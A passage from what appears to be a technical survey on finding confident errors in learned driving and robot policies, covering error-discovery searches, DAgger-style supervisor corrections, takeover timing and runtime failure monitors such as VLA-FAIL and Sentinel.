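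In the merging-car example, labeling a random 20% of the accepted actions would take 1,604 labels and find about 12 of the 60 confident errors. A search that singled out the group with slowly closing cars could find 45 errors with 150 labels, plus a few more labels to test the other groups.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four data sets, with a confidence threshold of 0.65 and a budget of 20% of the confident predictions. They measured how concentrated the errors were using entropy, which is lower when errors fall in fewer groups. Entropy was 32% to 37% lower with the method's groups than with random groups of the same sizes. They also measured regret, which is the shortfall from always choosing the best group. The whole search had lower regret than random sampling, choosing the least confident cases, and two methods that chose the cases furthest from the training data. On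 the pet photographs, the search used few labels on white cats, which the classifier had seen in training, and many on white and brown dogs, which the classifier had not.

The search would work poorly for state C. Because the record doesn't show the hidden car, finding one such error doesn't help find the next, and no method can do better than random sampling.

In *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, Maurer and Bennette (2018) object that some confident errors are expected, since even a perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong 35% of the time when its confidence is 0.65. They instead search for places where errors are more common than the confidence implies. Their reward for finding an error at confidence c is ln(1 / (1 − c)), which is 1.05 at 0.65 and 4.0 at 0.982. They also favour errors that are spread across the data.

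They found that when the threshold was this low, labeling the least confident accepted cases could reveal more errors than a more sophisticated search. But many of those errors were to be expected, and a threshold of 0.9 would have prevented them.

In any audit, it is useful to compare the number of errors implied by the classifier's average confidence with the number found, both overall and in specific situations. Suppose the actions accepted from a car's classifier have an average confidence of 0.98, both overall and when another car is slowly approaching. That average implies about 160 errors among all 8,020 actions, but the auditor found only 60, so the classifier's confidence looks too low overall. Among the 150 actions taken when another car was slowly approaching, the same average implies 3 errors, but the auditor found 45.

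### Blind spots in learned agents

In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) extended the search to agents that choose actions. They call a state a blind spot if the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to the agent. By this definition, the record in state C is a blind spot, even though merging is right in most of the situations that produce it.

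Matheson (2019), in *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"*, gives the example of a driverless car that can't distinguish an ambulance from a large white car. If the car acts correctly in nine out of ten such encounters, a majority vote labels the situation safe. Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead use each state's mix of labels to estimate how likely it is to be a blind spot, then train a second classifier to extend these estimates to unlabeled states. This works only if blind spots tend to occur with something the agent can observe, such as a vehicle's size.

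The method was tested on two simple video games with a simulated supervisor. In one, the agent flew a bird between pipes without knowing which pipes made flying high dangerous. The agent asked for help wherever the second classifier predicted a blind spot. The table shows results with a lenient supervisor, who objected only to serious mistakes.

| Source of the feedback | Reward | Share of steps on which the agent asked |
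|---|---|---|
| None; the agent never asked | −316 | 0% |
| Expert demonstrations, with harmless differences removed | −373 | 5% |
| Expert demonstrations, with every difference counted | −186 | 23% |
| Corrections while the agent acted | −125 | 14% |
| None; the agent always asked | 13 | 100% |

Corrections worked best because the agent reached dangerous states that the expert avoided. Even with corrections, though, the agent earned far less reward than when it always asked. With the filtered demonstrations, it did even worse than when it never asked. The expert flew low from the start, so the demonstrations contained little evidence that flying high was dangerous. An auditor should therefore test the system on recordings of experts and also let it choose its own actions, in a simulator or under close supervision.

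### Newer methods for finding systematic errors

Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026), in *FALCON-Discover*, rank predictions for review using four signals: confidence, distance from the training data, agreement among nearby examples, and stability. To measure stability, they blend a case with nearby examples in proportions of 10%, 20% and 30% and see how the prediction changes. One of their scores is

0.7 × average change in probability + 0.3 × share of blends that change the decision

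The rankings were tested on seven tabular data sets with a confidence threshold of 0.9, assuming a person could review 5% to 20% of cases. On some data sets, the rankings found far more confident errors than the best earlier score, but the best combination of signals varied. Where confident errors were very rare, the results were unreliable.

State B shows why one signal is not enough. Blending it with the demonstration of a 15 m gap changes only the closing speed, which the car's formula ignores, so the stability score is 0 and only the distance indicates a problem.

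Other methods start from errors that someone has already labeled and look for what those errors have in common. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier that first predicts concepts people can name, such as "medium size", and then predicts the class from them. The method finds the concepts that most affect the wrong answers, groups the errors by those concepts, and uses the concept names to describe each group.

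The test used data sets with known error groups and measured how many of the ten most typical members of a matching group really belonged to the known group. On bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, the share was 83%, compared with 62% for the best rival method. On a task of adding two handwritten digits, it was 100%, compared with 50%. In one group, the classifier mistook land birds for waterbirds based on their size, because about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds. The method requires concept labels, so it can't name a cause that nobody labeled.

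Grouping errors also requires labels. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) ask a person to confirm only selected members of each group. For several groups of mistakes in detecting toxic comments, they achieved competitive accuracy using 2% to 10% of the available group-membership labels.

A search can also generate new test cases. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to find failures in models that work with images and text. Its failure discovery rate was 47.6%, or 50.7% with additional supervised training, compared with 39.9% for the best method without reinforcement learning. This rate measures how well the search finds failures, not how often the model fails in ordinary use, so an auditor should keep these cases separate from the random sample.

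In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) asked people and a language model to explain confident errors, suggest where similar ones might occur, and write new training examples. Retraining on these examples reduced confident errors by 16% on average when people wrote them and by 22% when the language model did.

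### How much a clean audit proves

Suppose an audit finds no confident errors at all. If the true error rate among accepted actions is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent actions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 / n

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the first two rates in the table below. The last column applies each rate to a system that takes 10,000 actions a day.

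| Independent accepted actions without an error | Highest plausible error rate | Confident errors a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,390 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Because only accepted actions count, an auditor needs to test about 3,740 states to get 3,000 accepted actions at a coverage of 80.2%. If one of those 3,000 is a confident error, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 0.16%, or 16 errors a day.

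The calculation also assumes that the actions are independent, and states from one drive are not. A car that records ten states a second collects 3,000 in five minutes, but many of them show the same vehicles in almost the same positions. A common approximation for the effective number of independent actions is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of actions per drive and ρ is the correlation between errors within a drive. With 3,000 actions from 30 drives and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 3,000 / 20.8, or about 144. The highest plausible error rate is then about 2%, which means 200 errors a day instead of 10.

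We can't estimate ρ from an audit that finds no errors, so counting whole drives is safer. If 30 independent drives contain no confident error, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 9.5% of drives would contain one. GS and colleagues also count whole episodes, and reset their simulator to a new random state before each one. By their method, 45 episodes without a failure establish with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%. *Physical AI* points out that separate trials on a real robot may still be correlated, because they can share an operator or a physical setup.

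These limits apply only to the conditions the auditor sampled. GS and colleagues therefore repeat their test with different levels of sensor and movement noise, and approve a policy only for the conditions in which it passes. A new road, camera or classifier version requires a new audit. Adding demonstrations also requires one, because it can change the distance threshold even if the classifier stays the same.

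In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) reports that a robot policy succeeded in 97.65% of trials on a standard set of tasks in one simulator, but in none of 68 industrial scenarios in another. The other six learned policies Kim tested also failed all 68 scenarios, while a scripted controller completed every one. Such uniform failure may partly reflect how Kim connected the policies to the second simulator, but an operator would also need to find and fix that kind of fault before release.

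## Using a supervisor's corrections

In all 60 confident errors from the merging audit, the car acted without requesting help, so the teacher could not supply the right action. Someone has to notice such a mistake and correct it. Chernova and Veloso's Corrective Demonstration lets the learner use such corrections alongside the requests for help that the gate triggers.

### How Corrective Demonstration works

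Whenever the learner acts without asking, it stores the state in which it made the decision. While it carries out the action, it checks at every time step whether the teacher has stepped in. If so, it does the following:

1. Pair the stored state with the action the teacher supplies.
2. Add this pair to the demonstrations.
3. Retrain the classifier and recompute the confidence and distance thresholds.

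Storing the earlier state is important because a mistake often becomes visible only when it is too late to avoid. For example, by the time the teacher sees the car driving too close behind another one, the car should already have changed lanes, so "change lanes" is the right label for the earlier state. A correction also provides more information than a penalty, which rules out one action without identifying the right one.

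The learner keeps only one such state and overwrites it the next time it makes a decision alone. If the teacher reacts one decision too late, the learner applies the correction to the newer state instead of the one the teacher meant to correct.

### The highway experiment

Chernova and Veloso compared five ways of choosing demonstrations on their simulated highway, which has three lanes and a shoulder on each side. The learner chose to keep straight, shift left or shift right based on four features (its lane and the distance to the nearest car in each lane). One of the two researchers was the only teacher. She answered on a keyboard, and the simulator paused whenever the learner asked for an answer.

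All five learners started with the same 300 demonstrations. The final test was 1,000 time steps on a stretch of road that none of them had trained on, and the main measure was the share of time spent touching another car. A car that always stayed in the middle lane would score 30%, and the teacher scored 0%.

| Who chose the demonstrations | Demonstrations | Time touching another car |
|---|---|---|
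| The teacher, anticipating what would help | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| The learner, with one confidence threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| The learner, with several thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| The teacher, only by correcting mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| The learner, with several thresholds, and the teacher, by correcting mistakes | 703 | 0% |

The learners in the second and third rows trained until they stopped requesting demonstrations, yet they still collided with other cars. More practice would not have helped, because a learner gets no new demonstrations once it stops requesting them. Only the two methods that used corrections eliminated collisions on the test road.

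The first row shows that knowing the task is not enough to choose good demonstrations. The teacher had to guess where the classifier was weak, and the classifier's behavior changed sharply as she added examples. After 500 demonstrations, it mostly drove on the empty left shoulder and had few collisions. After 600, it preferred the centre lane but had not learned to avoid the cars there, and it spent 38.8% of the time touching a car.

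In the combined method, the learner's requests produced 83% of all demonstrations. It rarely asked near the end, and 73% of the last 100 demonstrations were corrections. The learner therefore benefited most from requests early on, when it was often unsure, and from corrections once it was confident.

Using corrections alone took 156 fewer demonstrations than the combined method, but the learner collided 278 times during training instead of 188. The combined method thus needed about 1.7 extra demonstrations for each collision it avoided, which is worthwhile for almost any real vehicle.

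The test lasted little more than three minutes at the simulator's normal speed, so a score of 0% does not show that the corrections removed every confident error. When training with corrections alone, Chernova and Veloso slowed the simulator from five frames a second to two so that the teacher could correct accurately, a step that isn't possible on a real road.

### Correcting state B

With only the confidence threshold, the merging car pulls out in state B, where the gap is 15 m and a car is closing from behind at 6 m/s. If the teacher corrects this to "stay", the correction is the first example with a closing speed other than 0, so training on it moves that feature's weight away from 0. After three training steps of size 0.1 on this weight alone, the weight is −1.05 and p(merge) in state B has fallen from 0.982 to 0.09, so the car now stays without asking.

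The weight now has the right sign but is too small. The corrected rule requires about 1.3 m of extra gap for every 1 m/s of closing speed, but a safe merge needs 3 m. At a closing speed of 4 m/s, the safe gap is 22.5 m, but the car still merges into a 20 m gap with a confidence of 0.98, so the teacher has to correct it again.

Repeated corrections of this kind can make the car too cautious. If every example with an approaching car is labeled "stay", nothing in the data stops the weight from falling further. At a weight of −5.2, the car would stay without asking when the gap is 20 m and the closing speed is 2 m/s, even though merging is safe there. The teacher also has to correct needless caution or demonstrate some safe merges in front of slowly approaching cars.

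### Correcting state C

Correcting state C creates a contradiction, because the new example is labeled "stay" and the original demonstration with the same record is labeled "merge".

A classifier flexible enough to treat this state separately would give each action a probability of 0.5, so the car would ask. With the merging car's simple rule, the correction also reduces certainty at other gaps. Refitting the rule's slope and midpoint with the correction lowers p(merge) at 15 m from 0.982 to about 0.93, which is still high enough for the car to merge without asking, but the car now asks over 53% of the demonstrated range, up from 37%. A second identical correction lowers p(merge) at 15 m to about 0.87, and the car then asks there too.

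How long the car keeps asking depends on how often a hidden car enters the gap. Suppose the teacher watches the road and answers correctly each time. If a hidden car enters 20% of such gaps, about 80% of the answers are "merge". The flexible classifier's confidence then settles near 0.8, and the car keeps asking indefinitely. If a hidden car enters only 2% of the gaps, confidence climbs back toward 0.98. After one correction, eight more answers of "merge" bring it to 0.9, and the car merges alone again until the next hidden car arrives.

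The designer can solve this problem by adding a sensor that detects the second car, but not by collecting more corrections. The designer must also add the new measurement to the old examples, for instance from video. The corrections and the original demonstrations then describe different states, so they no longer contradict each other.

Corrections also depend on what the teacher looks at. *Confidence-Based Robot Policy Learning from Demonstration* (Chernova, 2009) describes a teaching interface that displays the robot's recorded state to help the teacher give correct demonstrations. But a teacher who relied on that display alone in state C would answer "merge". The labels would then agree with one another, and nobody would discover the missing fact.

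Chernova also describes a method that treats some conflicting demonstrations as a choice between equally good actions. This suits a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side. The method could be dangerous in state C, because the conflict comes from a hidden car and only one of the actions is safe. Someone needs to find out why the labels conflict before telling the system that either action is acceptable.

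### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states

A policy's mistakes can also lead it into states that no teacher has demonstrated, where its next action is even less reliable. García and Fernández's helicopter crashed in this way when its policy always copied the action from the nearest stored case.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how these errors compound. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε in the states an expert visits, and a task takes T steps. If mistakes did not affect later states, the policy would make T × ε mistakes on average. But one early mistake may cause errors at every remaining step, so the upper limit on the average is T² × ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is up to 10 mistakes instead of 0.1.

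Their answer is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the expert's answers in the states that the learner itself reaches. In its basic form, it works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier examples and retrain.
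5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

Over the rounds, the training set comes to include the states the policy is likely to encounter. If the expert can quickly recover from any single mistake, the number of mistakes then grows in proportion to T instead of T². This still depends on how well some policy can fit all the answers. No policy can fit them all in state C, because identical records carry different labels.

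It is hard for a person to say what to do in every state. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that the work is tiring and that people drive badly when their steering has no effect on the car. Some versions of DAgger choose at random, at each step, whether to carry out the expert's action or the learner's, which can feel to the expert like a delay in the controls.

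### Who decides when to hand over

Later methods reduce this work by getting the expert's input on only some states or giving the expert control for part of the task. They differ mainly in who or what decides when to do this.

In SafeDAgger, Zhang and Cho use a second classifier to predict whether the policy's action will differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. If so, the expert drives, and only those states go into the training set. In their racing simulator, they measured only the difference in steering angle, so a failure to brake did not count as a reason to hand over. Someone reviewing a similar system should check which errors its safety classifier has learned to predict.

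EnsembleDAgger uses several copies of the policy and hands control to the supervisor when their actions differ too much. ThriftyDAgger also uses disagreement to detect unfamiliar states, but it adds an estimate of the risk of failure and hands over control if either is high. Both methods can miss errors on which all the copies agree, although ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate may catch some of them.

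In *HG-DAgger* (HG stands for "human-gated"), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues let a driver decide when to intervene. The driver takes the wheel on seeing danger and returns control with a button, and the system learns only from the actions the driver takes while in control. They trained policies to steer a real car around simulated parked cars, then compared them over the same amount of driving data. The policy trained only on ordinary demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times. DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. The researchers caution that they had too little data for firm conclusions.

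HG-DAgger also records how much several copies of the policy disagree each time the driver takes over. It averages the last quarter of these values to set a threshold for unsafe disagreement. In simulation, policies started from states where disagreement was above the threshold had about 12 times as many collisions per metre as those started below it. A supervisor's takeovers can therefore help set an automatic gate, but the gate can catch only errors that make the copies disagree.

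The distance check is another way to choose which states to label. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) introduces a method called CRSAIL. The learner finishes an attempt, and the expert then labels only the states whose fifth-nearest example is too far away. The table shows how many expert answers each method used over a whole training run, as a share of DAgger's total.

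| Simulated task | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger | CRSAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a double pendulum | 10.0% | 9.8% | 3.4% |
| Pushing an object with an arm | 54.2% | 64.5% | 28.3% |
| Hopping on one leg | 86.2% | 27.6% | 36.7% |

CRSAIL did less well at hopping, where the expert usually fell after a few hops. Its examples therefore included many states from failing attempts, so being close to one of them didn't mean the robot was doing well.

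Firouzkouhi and colleagues also found that the distance threshold should stay fixed during training. When they recalculated it for each new policy, the learner kept querying the supervisor at about the same rate, even as its examples covered more of the states it visited. CRSAIL queries the supervisor only after an attempt is over, so it doesn't prevent mistakes during that attempt.

### Newer methods for timing a takeover

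Researchers in 2026 have paid more attention to when a takeover begins. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of timing on a simulated robot that had to open a drawer and grasp an object in an unfamiliar position. They had an expert take over at one of six fixed times and retrained the robot on the same number of expert actions for each. The retrained robot succeeded 42% of the time when the expert took over at the start, and 78% of the time when the expert took over at step 80. In the early takeover, the expert had used many of those actions to open the drawer, which the robot could already do.

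TimelyDAgger hands control of the robot to an expert when it detects unusual patterns in the network's internal features, then adjusts its threshold according to what the expert does. If the expert starts by reversing the robot's last movement, the takeover was probably too late, so the threshold falls. If the robot would have made the same movements as the expert, the takeover was probably too early, so the threshold rises.

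In 13 of 15 simulated settings, TimelyDAgger led to a higher success rate after retraining than the three alternatives. One alternative was meant to represent takeover by a person, but it was a fixed rule that handed over control after a failure. The expert was also simulated and could always complete the task. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the method times takeovers better than an attentive person would.

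In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) compared an automatic method with a human operator on a real two-armed robot. Their method finds past states that look like the current one and checks whether the robot's proposed movements resemble those made then. It uses separate thresholds for handing control to the operator and for returning it. The table gives averages over seven tasks after two rounds of training, with 25 test attempts per task.

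| Training | Success rate | Additional operator time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations only | 30.9% | None |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 465.5 s |
| Operator chose when to take over and hand back | 68.6% | 179.9 s |
| AutoIntervene chose | 80.0% | 122.9 s |

Tang and Zhi suggest that the operator often kept control after the problem was over, which added examples of things the robot could already do. The operator's choices still gave slightly better results on two of the seven tasks.

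A smaller test shows why AutoIntervene compares both states and actions. In ten trials, the researchers moved a box by 5 cm so that the robot's grasp would fail. The full method handed over control correctly every time and did not interrupt any of ten normal attempts. Without comparing states, it missed all ten failures because the proposed movements still resembled earlier successful ones. Without comparing actions, it caught nine but often returned control at the wrong time.

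Another approach is to judge the robot's actions by their results. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a separate model to estimate from video how much of the task is complete. The operator takes over when this estimate drops or stops rising. On four real tasks, two rounds of corrections raised the average success rate from 49% to 64%. ThriftyDAgger reached 52.5%, and a method based on the policy's own uncertainty reached 55%. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts per task, so small differences may be due to chance.

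Because this model doesn't rely on the policy's confidence, it can detect a failure even when that confidence is high. But it detects the failure only after it has begun, and a stalled robot may continue for several seconds. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the model's use where the risk is high or recovery is difficult.

Some systems avoid a full handover. *BlenDAgger* (2026) describes one that mixes the person's corrections with the policy's actions, so the two share control.

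### The supervisor's attention

Automatic handover reduces the need to watch, but it can fail in the same states as the gate. Someone still has to watch the system act to find the remaining confident errors. In the merging audit, about one in 134 actions that passed both checks was wrong, so a supervisor would have to stay attentive through long runs of correct actions to catch each error.

This becomes harder as the policy improves. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, expect supervisors to trust a better policy more and so react more slowly. In their driving simulator, people sometimes waited to see whether the car would recover, and sometimes took over too late to prevent a crash.

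A teacher supervising several robots can more easily miss a confident mistake. Chernova's system let one person teach up to seven robots, because each robot stopped and waited when it was unsure. A robot that is confidently wrong doesn't wait, so it may make its mistake while the teacher is looking at another robot.

### Late and mistaken corrections

A late correction can teach the wrong lesson. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a robot that veers off its path toward a tree. If the supervisor takes over just before the crash, the robot learns how to avoid a nearby tree, but it may not learn to stay on the path.

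They measured the effect by training a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger, using a computer program as the expert. They kept the amount of expert data the same and varied the delay before the expert took over.

| Delay before takeover | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 |
| Average | 3,714 |
| High | 3,343 |

The policy trained with long delays also ended its attempts early about three times as often as the one trained with short delays.

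Zhu and colleagues reduce this problem by asking supervisors to rate, on a four-point scale, how late each takeover was. Their method, LfDI, uses the ratings to estimate which earlier actions led to the takeover and trains the policy to avoid them. On a simulated highway, 34% of LfDI's drives ended in a crash or with the car off the road, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. With cruder estimates of the delay, LfDI's rate rose to 58%. Its policy also drove slightly more slowly, and training it required more than 2,200 takeovers, which is considerable human work.

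Corrections can also be wrong. Suppose the merging car correctly joins a clear 15 m gap, but the teacher misjudges the traffic and corrects it to "stay". The new example is identical to a valid correction in state C. An engineer can't tell from the record alone whether the teacher made a mistake or the sensors missed a car. Keeping video with each correction lets the engineer check.

Automatically deleting examples that contradict their neighbours would remove many good corrections too, just as an outlier filter can remove a rare but correct demonstration. *Physical AI* notes that adding corrections helps only when they are accurate and cover the relevant failures.

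### Actions that cannot be undone

A correction made after a collision may prevent the next one, but it doesn't undo the first. The guarantee for DAgger includes this limitation. Let u be the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes control immediately afterwards. With enough rounds of training, the policy's total extra cost is at most about

u × T × ε

where ε is now the error rate of the best single policy on the states collected during training, and each step costs at most 1.

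If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is small. With u = 2, T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is 0.2. If a mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u may be as large as T, and the extra cost can reach 10, the same as the limit for ordinary training on demonstrations. Ross and colleagues therefore promise little improvement on tasks where even an expert cannot recover from a mistake.

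Kelly and colleagues likewise warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a person can't quickly recognise danger and react. State B is close to that limit, since the supervisor has two and a half seconds before the gap disappears to notice the approaching car, realise that the merging car has ignored it, and steer back.

Chernova and Veloso's learner had 188 collisions during training, even though it could ask for help. Those collisions harmed no one because they happened in a simulator. For a real car, the designer should collect the teacher's corrections in simulation or on a closed track, or have the car propose each merge and wait for approval, so that the teacher can correct a decision before the car acts on it.

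## Monitoring the system while it acts and limiting its actions

The gate in Confident Execution runs before an action starts, and the learner doesn't choose again until the action ends. In state B, the merging car therefore keeps pulling out while another car closes from behind at 6 m/s. A monitor that keeps measuring during the merge collects evidence that did not exist when the learner chose to merge.

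### Evidence that appears after an action begins

Suppose the car forecasts that the 15 m gap will stay the same length, as gaps did in every demonstration, and abandons the merge if the measured gap differs from the forecast by more than 1 m. In state B, it abandons the merge after 0.17 seconds. Rerunning the ordinary gate during the merge would also work, but more slowly, because the gap takes 0.38 seconds to fall below 12.75 m, where confidence drops below 0.9. After 0.83 seconds, the gap is down to 10 m and the classifier switches to "stay", contradicting the merge in progress.

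Signs of trouble include an outcome that differs from its forecast and a plan that contradicts the previous one. Lack of progress is also a sign, but it takes longer to detect. If a merge normally takes three seconds and the car is still straddling the line after six, something is wrong even if every measurement looks ordinary.

Agia built Sentinel, a robot monitor that checks for contradictory plans and lack of progress. Many learned robot policies plan a short run of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. Sentinel samples many plans at each step, measures how much the overlapping parts of successive plans differ, and adds up the differences over the attempt. It also uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to assess from video whether the robot is making progress.

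In simulated tasks where the robot mostly stalled or drifted, comparing plans caught only 44% of failures, because a stalled robot can make the same useless plan every time. Adding the video check raised this to 93% but also raised the false-alarm rate by 7%. Agia found that GPT-4o labeled every successful attempt at a box-closing task a failure when shown a single image, but passed 91% of them when shown video. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is fast enough for a stalled robot but far too slow for a merging car.

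### Two signals and one alarm

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for vision-language-action models (VLAs), the family of robot policies that includes OpenVLA. The monitor combines two signals and is designed to run at every step without needing recorded failures.

The first signal measures how unusual the network's features are just before its last layer. The network has one set of features for each movement in the plan. Seligmann and colleagues run the training data through the network once and record, for each position s in the plan, the average features μₛ and their covariance Σₛ, which describes how the features vary separately and together. During an attempt, they compute the squared Mahalanobis distance

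Dₛ = (fₛ − μₛ)ᵀ Σₛ⁻¹ (fₛ − μₛ)

where fₛ is the current set of features. With a single feature, this is the squared number of standard deviations from the average. If the average is 2, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the current value is 4, the distance is 16. The score is the largest distance at any position, so one strange movement in the plan is enough to raise it.

The policies in the study start from random numbers and refine them into movements, so their features change from run to run even when the scene doesn't. To remove this variation, the monitor always computes its features from the same random starting point. It also keeps a separate average for each position in the plan. With one average for the whole plan, its score on a kitchen task fell from a perfect 1.00 to 0.67 for one policy.

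The second signal measures disagreement between overlapping plans. Suppose the robot's last plan put the gripper at 12, 13 and 14 cm along one axis for the next three moments, and its new plan puts it at 12, 10 and 8 cm. The differences are 0, 3 and 6 cm, which average 3 cm. The monitor divides this average by the range of the new plan, which is 4 cm, and gets 0.75. This division makes the same disagreement count for more during a slow, precise movement than during a fast one. The monitor averages this ratio over the three dimensions of the gripper's position.

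A robot may have a good reason to change its plan once, so the monitor smooths the signal. Each new score is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest disagreement. If the disagreement jumps from 0.2 to 1.0 for a single step, the score rises only to 0.28. If it stays at 1.0 and the threshold is 0.6, the alarm goes off at the seventh step. Smoothing therefore reduces false alarms but delays the alarm when the disagreement persists.

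The monitor gives an alarm if either signal passes its own threshold, which comes from successful attempts by conformal prediction.

### Six tasks and two policies

Seligmann and colleagues tested the monitor on a real robot with two policies, π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA, and recorded about 80 attempts at each task with each policy. The Blocks and Stack T tasks require precision, Cups allows more than one method, Kitchen and Drawer have several stages, and Mixer depends on the instruction.

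The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are real failures, and recall is the share of failures that trigger an alarm. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the policy's failure rate. That rate differs between tasks, so scores are best compared within a row and for the same policy.

| Task | X-VLA: features | X-VLA: plans | X-VLA: both | π0.5: features | π0.5: plans | π0.5: both |
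|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Drawer | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Cups | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Stack T | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Mixer | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

On Kitchen with π0.5, plan disagreement was almost perfect and feature distance was poor. On Drawer, feature distance was better with both policies. Seligmann and colleagues observed that plan disagreement is highest when a robot in trouble makes rapid, jerky movements. Feature distance tends to work better when the robot keeps repeating a failed movement or falls back on a default action that doesn't fit the scene.

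Combining feature distance with plan disagreement beat both signals used alone in only 3 of the 12 cases, and by at most 0.03. An alarm that either signal can trigger also has the false alarms of both, which is why the combination did much worse than plan disagreement alone on Kitchen with π0.5. Averaged over the table, plan disagreement alone scores 0.89 and the combination 0.86. A designer might still combine them because feature distance often gives an earlier alarm, and because the designer may not know in advance how a robot will fail.

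Results at a fixed threshold were more uneven. On Mixer with π0.5, the combined alarm never went off in a successful attempt, but it caught only 33% of failures. On Drawer with the same policy, it caught 69% of failures but also went off in a third of the successful attempts. This is partly because each threshold was set from only 20 successes. With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the conformal rule sets the threshold at the highest of the 20 scores, so one success with an unusually high score can make the monitor far less sensitive. On Blocks with π0.5, feature distance caught 3% of failures at its threshold, while plan disagreement caught 82%.

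No single kind of evidence was best in every test that Seligmann and colleagues ran. A monitor that forecasts the robot's position and compares the forecast with the measured position beat their own method, VLA-FAIL, on Drawer with π0.5, by 0.72 to 0.68. On Kitchen with X-VLA, however, the monitor scored 0.52 and VLA-FAIL scored 1.00.

VLA-FAIL adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step. It requires the data used to adapt the policy to its tasks, and it requires successive plans to overlap. Seligmann and colleagues warn that it offers no formal guarantee and cannot be the only protection when people are nearby.

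### Monitors that use other data

Other monitors differ mainly in whether they learn from failures. FAIL-Detect learns what the robot's observations look like in successful attempts and flags improbable ones. FIPER combines a similar test with a measure of how widely the policy's sampled plans vary. SAFE trains a classifier on the policy's internal features, using attempts labeled as successes or failures.

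*Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) uses labeled attempts to choose between three responses. A small network assesses how unusual the first image and the instruction are. If they seem familiar, the robot acts. If they seem doubtful, the robot's vision-language model describes the scene and suggests intermediate steps, and the system adds this text to the instruction and checks again. If they seem foreign or the second check also fails, the robot abstains. The best version reached an F1 score, which balances precision and recall, of 87.5%, and 83% with only 5% of the training data. But it chooses at the first time step, so it can't respond if a cup slips halfway through.

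Before the robot moves, the monitor in *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts how the scene will look after the proposed movements and estimates the risk of failure from that prediction.

| Monitor | Recorded attempts it needs | What can trigger it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | Successes | An unfamiliar scene | A wrong action in a familiar scene |
| FIPER | Successes | An unfamiliar scene or scattered plans | The same wrong plan every time |
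| SAFE | Successes and failures | Internal features like those in past failures | A new kind of failure |
| Act, think or abstain | Successes and failures | An unusual scene or instruction at the start | Anything that goes wrong later |
| ReAP | Successes and failures | A current or predicted scene like those in past failures | A failure that looks like success on camera |

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests several of these methods as monitors of OpenVLA on simulated tasks left out of the monitors' training. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, so guessing scores 0.5. SAFE scored 0.775, FIPER's measure of scattered plans 0.604, and FAIL-Detect 0.545. Four measures of the policy's confidence, based on its own output probabilities, scored between 0.49 and 0.53, about the same as guessing.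 The paper's own method scored 0.834. It also learns from labeled attempts, but it looks for the moment when a failed attempt went wrong instead of treating every step in it as bad.

An accurate monitor can still raise its alarm too late. In Liu and colleagues' test on OpenVLA, FIPER had the highest balanced accuracy, at 0.808 compared with 0.770 for ReAP. But on average, FIPER raised its alarm 81% of the way through a failed attempt, compared with 33% for ReAP. These averages count a missed failure as 100%.

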